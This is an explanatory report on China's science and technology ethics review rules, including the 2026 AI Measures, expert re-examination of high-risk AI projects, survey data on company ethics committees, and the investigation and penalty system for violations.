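A case must go to a full meeting if the reviewers reach a negative conclusion, have doubts about the content, or disagree with one another, or if a member requests a meeting. Two members can therefore approve a project by themselves but cannot reject one. The 2026 AI Measures do not list a member's request as a ground for a meeting, but a member who wants one will usually have a doubt or disagreement that requires it anyway.

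The reviewers must record why they used the simplified procedure, and the committee can adjust how often it follows up on the project. In medicine, a participating institution's committee can also use the procedure to confirm the lead institution's review of a joint study.

### Expert re-examination

The full list of research that needs expert re-examination has seven entries:

1. synthesis of new species with a major impact on human life and health, values or the environment;
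2. introduction of human stem cells into animal embryos or fetuses that then develop in an animal's womb;
3. basic research that alters the nuclear genetic material of human germ cells, fertilised eggs or embryos before implantation;
4. clinical studies of invasive brain-computer interfaces for neurological and mental illness;
5. human-machine systems with a strong influence on behaviour, emotions or health;
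6. algorithmic models, applications and systems able to mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
7. highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

The last three also make up the list annexed to the 2026 AI Measures. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) compares that list with the high-risk categories in the EU's AI Act, but explains that the list only triggers an extra review and does not formally classify AI systems.

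After the committee passes a listed project at its initial review, the institution applies for re-examination. For AI projects, centrally owned state enterprises and institutions directly under central bodies apply to the relevant national ministry, and others apply to their provincial department. The ministry or department forms a panel of at least five experts, including specialists in the field and in ethics or law. Nobody from the initial review committee may take part.

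The panel must consider the needs of technological development and the state of Chinese science when it judges whether the committee's opinion is reasonable, which gives it some latitude towards research that the country considers important. It can only agree or disagree with the committee's opinion, and either decision needs the support of two-thirds of all its members, or four in a panel of five.

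The institution should generally receive the result within 30 days of the department or ministry receiving its application, and its committee then makes the final decision. If the committee approves the project, it follows up at least every six months. A major change in risk requires a new review and another re-examination.

Projects can skip re-examination if a government approval system already makes ethical compliance a condition of approval or part of its supervision. Article 26 of the 2026 AI Measures extends this exemption to registration and filing in areas such as recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. A public chatbot on the list might therefore avoid re-examination, but only if the filing process includes a real check of its ethical compliance. The company would still need approval from its own ethics committee.

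### The emergency procedure

Under the 2023 Measures, a committee should generally finish its review within 72 hours in a public emergency, including any expert re-examination. Committees must write emergency procedures and train for them in advance, and they can sort projects by urgency and create a fast track.

For listed AI projects, the 2026 AI Measures generally allow 36 hours for the initial review, before re-examination. If a committee accepted an application for review of a model for allocating ventilators during an epidemic at 9 a.m. on a Monday, it should finish the initial review by 9 p.m. on Tuesday. The panel and the committee would then have until 9 a.m. on Thursday to complete the process. The AI Measures do not repeat that the 72 hours include re-examination, but the general rule applies.

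Under the 2023 Measures, members with relevant expertise must take part in an emergency review. If the committee has no such members, it must invite advisers. The 2026 AI Measures provide for inviting advisers only "where necessary", though the stricter general rule probably still applies. It is less clear whether five members must attend an emergency review, because that requirement appears among the rules for the general procedure.

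Article 39 forbids anyone to use an emergency as an excuse to avoid review or lower its standards. The epidemic model would need the same evidence on bias and human control as in an ordinary year. A company's wish to launch before a competitor would not justify using the emergency procedure.

### A worked timeline

Suppose a private company in Shanxi develops software that controls ventilation in a coal mine. The software can stop a fan or seal a tunnel without waiting for an operator, which places it on the list as a highly autonomous system in a dangerous setting. The company has its own ethics committee, and no existing approval process checks the software's ethics.

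| Date | Step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The committee accepts the complete application and chooses the general procedure | The 30 days begin |
| 31 March 2027 | The committee passes the project at its initial review | 30 days from acceptance |
| 7 April 2027 | The provincial department receives the application for re-examination | None; assumed date |
| 7 May 2027 | The department reports that the expert panel agrees | 30 days from receipt |
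| 12 May 2027 | The committee gives final approval, and work can begin | None; assumed date |
| 11 June 2027 | The company registers the project on the national registration platform | 30 days from approval |
| 12 November 2027 | The committee completes its first follow-up review | Six months, counted from approval |
| 31 March 2028 | The company files its annual reports on the committee and the project | Annual deadline |

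In the table, the first 30-day limit applies to the initial review, because the committee cannot make a final decision before it hears from the panel. On these dates, the company waits 72 days between acceptance and the start of work. If the company decided in August to remove the operator's power to override the software, the project leader would have to report the change immediately. The committee would almost certainly treat the change as a major change in risk, and the project would need a new review and a second re-examination.

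## Compliance and penalties

The coal-mine company in the timeline has a working ethics committee, but few of the companies in a 2024 national survey had one. Xia, Wang and Ge (2026), in *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设*, analysed survey answers from 313 institutions, collected between May and July 2024, about six months after the 2023 Measures took effect. They had received 386 responses, but discarded duplicates and those from institutions outside fields such as medicine, life sciences and AI. The questionnaire went to institutions that had run national research projects in biomedicine and population health since 2016, and a person responsible for ethics review or management answered for each institution.

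| Type of institution | Surveyed | With written ethics rules | With a committee | With a committee of at least seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health institutions | 53 | 53 (100%) | 53 (100%) | 53 (100%) |
| Universities | 99 | 94 (94.9%) | 86 (86.9%) | 76 (76.8%) |
| Research institutes | 72 | 62 (86.1%) | 56 (77.8%) | 47 (65.3%) |
| Companies | 89 | 47 (52.8%) | 17 (19.1%) | 4 (4.5%) |

The last column leaves out committees with fewer than seven members, the legal minimum: 10 at universities, 9 at research institutes and 13 of the 17 at companies. These are the clearest sign of non-compliance in the survey, because voluntary committees must also meet the minimum.

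The 72 companies with no committee are harder to judge, so the 19.1% figure is not a compliance rate. Some may have lawfully entrusted their reviews to a hospital's committee or another outside one. Others may have had no duty to form a committee, since the "sensitive area" that triggers the duty is undefined.

The rates may also be higher than at other institutions, because the sample consists of organisations that won national biomedical projects, and such organisations are probably larger and better run than most. The 100% for health institutions is based on 53 organisations in a country with more than 38,000 hospitals. Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2024 that some private hospitals, disease control centres, blood banks and lower-grade hospitals do medical research without an ethics committee. They added that most companies and research institutes working on AI and similar technologies had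 not set one up, but gave no count.

Some of the answers seem overstated. Of the 89 companies, 84 said they assessed the risks of their research and 67 said they monitored ethical risks, but only 47 had written ethics rules. At least 37 of the companies that said they assessed risks therefore had no written rules, which suggests that many of these checks were informal. Across all types of institution, 82.4% had held some ethics training, but more than three in ten companies had never held any. Most of the training consisted of lectures and reading official documents, with little practice in reviewing cases.

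The survey predates the 2026 AI Measures, which may have prompted more companies to act. Soul, a Chinese social networking company, set up an AI ethics and governance committee in June 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026). One announcement is weak evidence about the industry, and a committee with that title might review individual projects or only advise on policy. The membership lists on the national registration platform could provide a much better count of committees. Officials could also use the lists to find undersized committees, but not to find institutions that failed to register a required committee.

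### Where reviews fall short

A committee of the right size can still review projects poorly. Zhou and colleagues describe several weaknesses but do not measure how common they are. In field interviews by Xia and colleagues, some institutions reported similar problems: too few qualified reviewers, inconsistent standards and gaps in following up projects.

The most serious of these weaknesses is the rubber-stamping of grant applications. It might appear in a committee's files as a batch of approvals dated just before a deadline, with brief minutes and no questions or requested changes. The dates alone prove little, because diligent committees are also busy before deadlines. An inspector would learn more by checking whether the minutes record discussion of each project's particular risks, and whether the committee reviewed the full plan once the grant was awarded. Zhou and colleagues want closer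 supervision and heavier punishment, while Xia and colleagues propose detailed inspection standards matched to each project's level of risk. Neither proposal would remove the deadline, but funders could help by accepting a provisional opinion with the application and releasing money only after a full review.

Follow-up gets less attention than the initial review, according to Zhou and colleagues. Lapses in follow-up are easier to spot, because each project's file should contain entries at the required intervals. A committee that has approved hundreds of projects but never received a report of a changed plan should also arouse suspicion. For listed projects, Zhou and colleagues suggest a continuous cycle of planning, checking and correction. Liu Junrong, the Guangzhou ethicist, told Zhang that researchers have to follow the approved plan and consent form in practice, not just on paper. A committee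 can't confirm that from documents alone, so it would need to visit some laboratories or speak to participants.

Membership and attendance lists should show the shortage of ethics expertise. Xia and colleagues found that committees at universities, research institutes and companies had too few members from ethics, law and sociology and were dominated by scientists from the institution's own field. Their sample was biomedical, which explains the large number of biomedical scientists but not the shortage of members from ethics or law.

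Provinces have begun to pool their experts. Zhou and colleagues report that Sichuan's science department asked institutions to nominate people with a senior title or a doctorate, a clean integrity record and knowledge of ethics rules, giving preference to those with training or experience in review. The department vetted the nominees and formed a provincial pool for expert re-examination and other work. Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Jiangsu were doing similar work. Training is also expanding. 广西医学会 (2026), Guangxi's medical association, reports that about 270 staff from health and research institutions attended a course on ethics review in August 2026. Such courses can improve existing reviewers, but a small company still has to persuade an ethicist or a lawyer to join its committee.

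Hospitals, by contrast, have too many inspectors. Health, drug and science authorities all supervise their research, and Zhou and colleagues say it is unclear which authority is responsible for what and that standards can conflict. Inspectors might check the same trial several times in one year and give different instructions for correcting the same consent form. Zhou and colleagues propose that national or provincial ethics commissions coordinate supervision to avoid duplicate inspections.

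Shanghai has created a body that could do this. The city's science commission (上海市科委) reports that it formed the first municipal science and technology ethics committee, adopted its working rules and held its first meeting in 2025. Chongqing's guidelines instead give institutions across the municipality a common reference for reviews. Neither step merges the inspectors' legal powers, and the 2026 AI Measures add another authority for AI projects, so a hospital that develops diagnostic software may now also have to deal with the industry authorities.

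### Certification and the national ethics society

Certification could address several of these weaknesses if an outside assessor checked a committee's files against a common standard. Article 41 of the 2023 Measures encourages but does not require institutions to seek certification.

In medicine, the World Federation of Chinese Medicine Societies has a centre for evaluating ethics committees, and the centre's head was one of the speakers at the Guangxi course. For AI, Article 9 of the 2026 AI Measures encourages institutions to certify their "ethics management systems", in Geopolitechs' translation. Certifying a management system is different from evaluating a committee, because a company could have an excellent system for identifying and recording risks, yet a committee that never refuses anything. Either kind of assessor would need to read a sample of decisions, including difficult ones,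 to learn much about the quality of review.

A national ethics society might eventually supply the common standards. The China Association for Science and Technology announced the society's registration on 27 November 2026 (*中国科技伦理学会登记成立*) and will supervise it. According to Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026), the society will work on ethics norms and standards, give professional advice and promote training. The Party and government leadership had called for such a body in 2022.

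The society is barely a week old, so it has no results to assess. Its hardest task may be reaching companies. In the 2024 survey, 25 of the 53 health institutions had discussed ethics governance with a scientific society or similar organisation, but only one of the 89 companies had.

### Who investigates a violation

Under Article 40 of the 2023 Measures, the Ministry of Science and Technology guides supervision nationally, while provincial departments and the ministries in charge of each industry supervise the institutions under them. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology leads AI ethics governance with other departments, and the Ministry of Science and Technology keeps its coordinating role.

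Any person or organisation may complain about a violation, either to the institution or to the competent authority, so a laboratory technician or a rival company could report a project. Article 31 of the 2026 AI Measures also requires authorities and institutions to set up channels for complaints.

The institution normally investigates first, which makes sense when a single researcher has ignored the committee. But an institution that wants to protect a grant or a product has a reason to find nothing wrong. Under Article 49, the authority directly above the institution therefore investigates when the institution or its leader is the suspect. If there is no such authority, as with most private companies, the provincial science department investigates. Provincial departments and ministries also handle major cases, and the funding department organises the investigation if the project has government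 money.

Article 47 lists the acts for which institutions and researchers can be punished:

- obtaining approval by fraud, or forging or altering review documents;
- starting a listed high-risk project without both ethics review and expert re-examination;
- starting any other project without the required approval;
- going beyond what the committee approved;
- interfering with or obstructing a review;
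- other violations of the Measures.

Failing to set up a required ethics committee, appointing too few members and failing to register all fall under the last item. They are still unlawful, but an official would have less guidance on how seriously to treat them than for a forged approval.

Under Article 48, committees and their members can be punished for favouritism, abuse of power, neglect of duty, or falsifying material to help an institution gain approval. Neglect could plausibly include approving applications without reading them, but it should not include a member's careful and reasonable judgement that later proves wrong.

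### The penalties

The 2023 Measures contain no fines because they are a normative document, and under Article 16 of China's Administrative Penalty Law only statutes, regulations and formal rules can establish administrative penalties. Articles 47 and 48 of the Measures therefore refer officials to other laws. They also provide for compensation where someone has caused damage, and for prosecution where the conduct is a crime.

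The most relevant statute is the Science and Technology Progress Law. Under Article 112, the researcher's institution or the authority in charge orders anyone whose research violates ethics to correct the violation. If the work received public money or produced unlawful income, the authority ends the project, recovers the money and confiscates the income. In serious cases, it also publicises the violation, imposes administrative penalties or disciplinary sanctions, and temporarily bars the offender from publicly funded research and from applying for related permits. The article does not set an amount for fines.

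The science ministry's *科学技术活动违规行为调查处理规定*, revised with effect from 20 March 2026, gives more detail on misconduct in research. An authority can issue a warning, summon the offender for a formal talk, suspend or end a project, recover public funds and ban the offender from publicly funded work. Bans depend on the damage:

| Effect on the project | Ban for an institution | Ban for a researcher |
|---|---|---|
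| Main tasks and core goals unaffected | Up to 2 years | Up to 3 years |
| Main tasks or core goals affected, with serious harm | 2 to 5 years | 3 to 5 years |
| Project stalled or far off course, or exceptionally serious harm | More than 5 years, or permanent | More than 5 years, or permanent |

These bans do not apply automatically to every ethics violation. The ministry's rules list falsification in grant applications and project reviews as misconduct, which would probably cover a forged ethics approval. A ban is compulsory for such falsification if it has a relatively large negative impact or causes a loss of at least 300,000 yuan of public money. For research that itself violates ethics, officials set the penalty under the relevant laws, but Article 47 allows them to use the rules' investigation procedure.

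A complaint must identify the offender and include evidence or leads that can be checked. The authority has 15 working days to decide whether to accept it, then six months to finish handling the case, which can be extended by another six months if the case is exceptionally complex. Officials may not pass the complaint to the accused person or institution, and retaliation against a complainant calls for a heavier penalty. Anyone punished can request a review within 15 days or go to court.

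For AI, Article 32 of the 2026 AI Measures names the Science and Technology Progress Law and three others, which carry much larger sums:

| Law | Conduct it punishes | Highest fine for an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 66 | Unlawful handling of personal data | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |
| Data Security Law, Article 45 | Failure to protect data | 2 million yuan, or 10 million where core state data are involved |
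| Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026 | Failure to protect networks | 10 million yuan, for exceptionally serious consequences |

The large fines are for breaches of data and security law, and skipping an ethics review is not in itself such a breach. If the ten-person recruitment start-up launched its software without a review but had collected and used the CVs lawfully, it would most likely be ordered to correct the violation and perhaps lose any unlawful income. A ban on public funding would have little effect, since the firm has none. If it had taken the CVs from a website without a legal basis, it could be fined under the privacy law, up to 1 million yuan if it refused to correct the problem and up to the higher maximum in serious cases. Individual managers could also be fined.

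The best-known Chinese case involving a forged ethics review predates the 2023 Measures. In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced the scientist He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for his part in creating gene-edited babies. The court found that He and two colleagues had forged ethics review documents, but it convicted them of practising medicine illegally. A 2021 amendment to the Criminal Law made implanting gene-edited human embryos a crime in serious cases, with a maximum sentence of seven years, so prosecutors no longer need to rely on the illegal practice offence in similar cases.

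It is hard to tell how often authorities punish less prominent violations. The 2023 Measures do not require them to publish penalties, and the science ministry's rules require publication only when a case has wide impact and attracts strong public attention, with exceptions for secrets and privacy. A university could therefore lose its funding for failing to conduct a review without the public learning of it.
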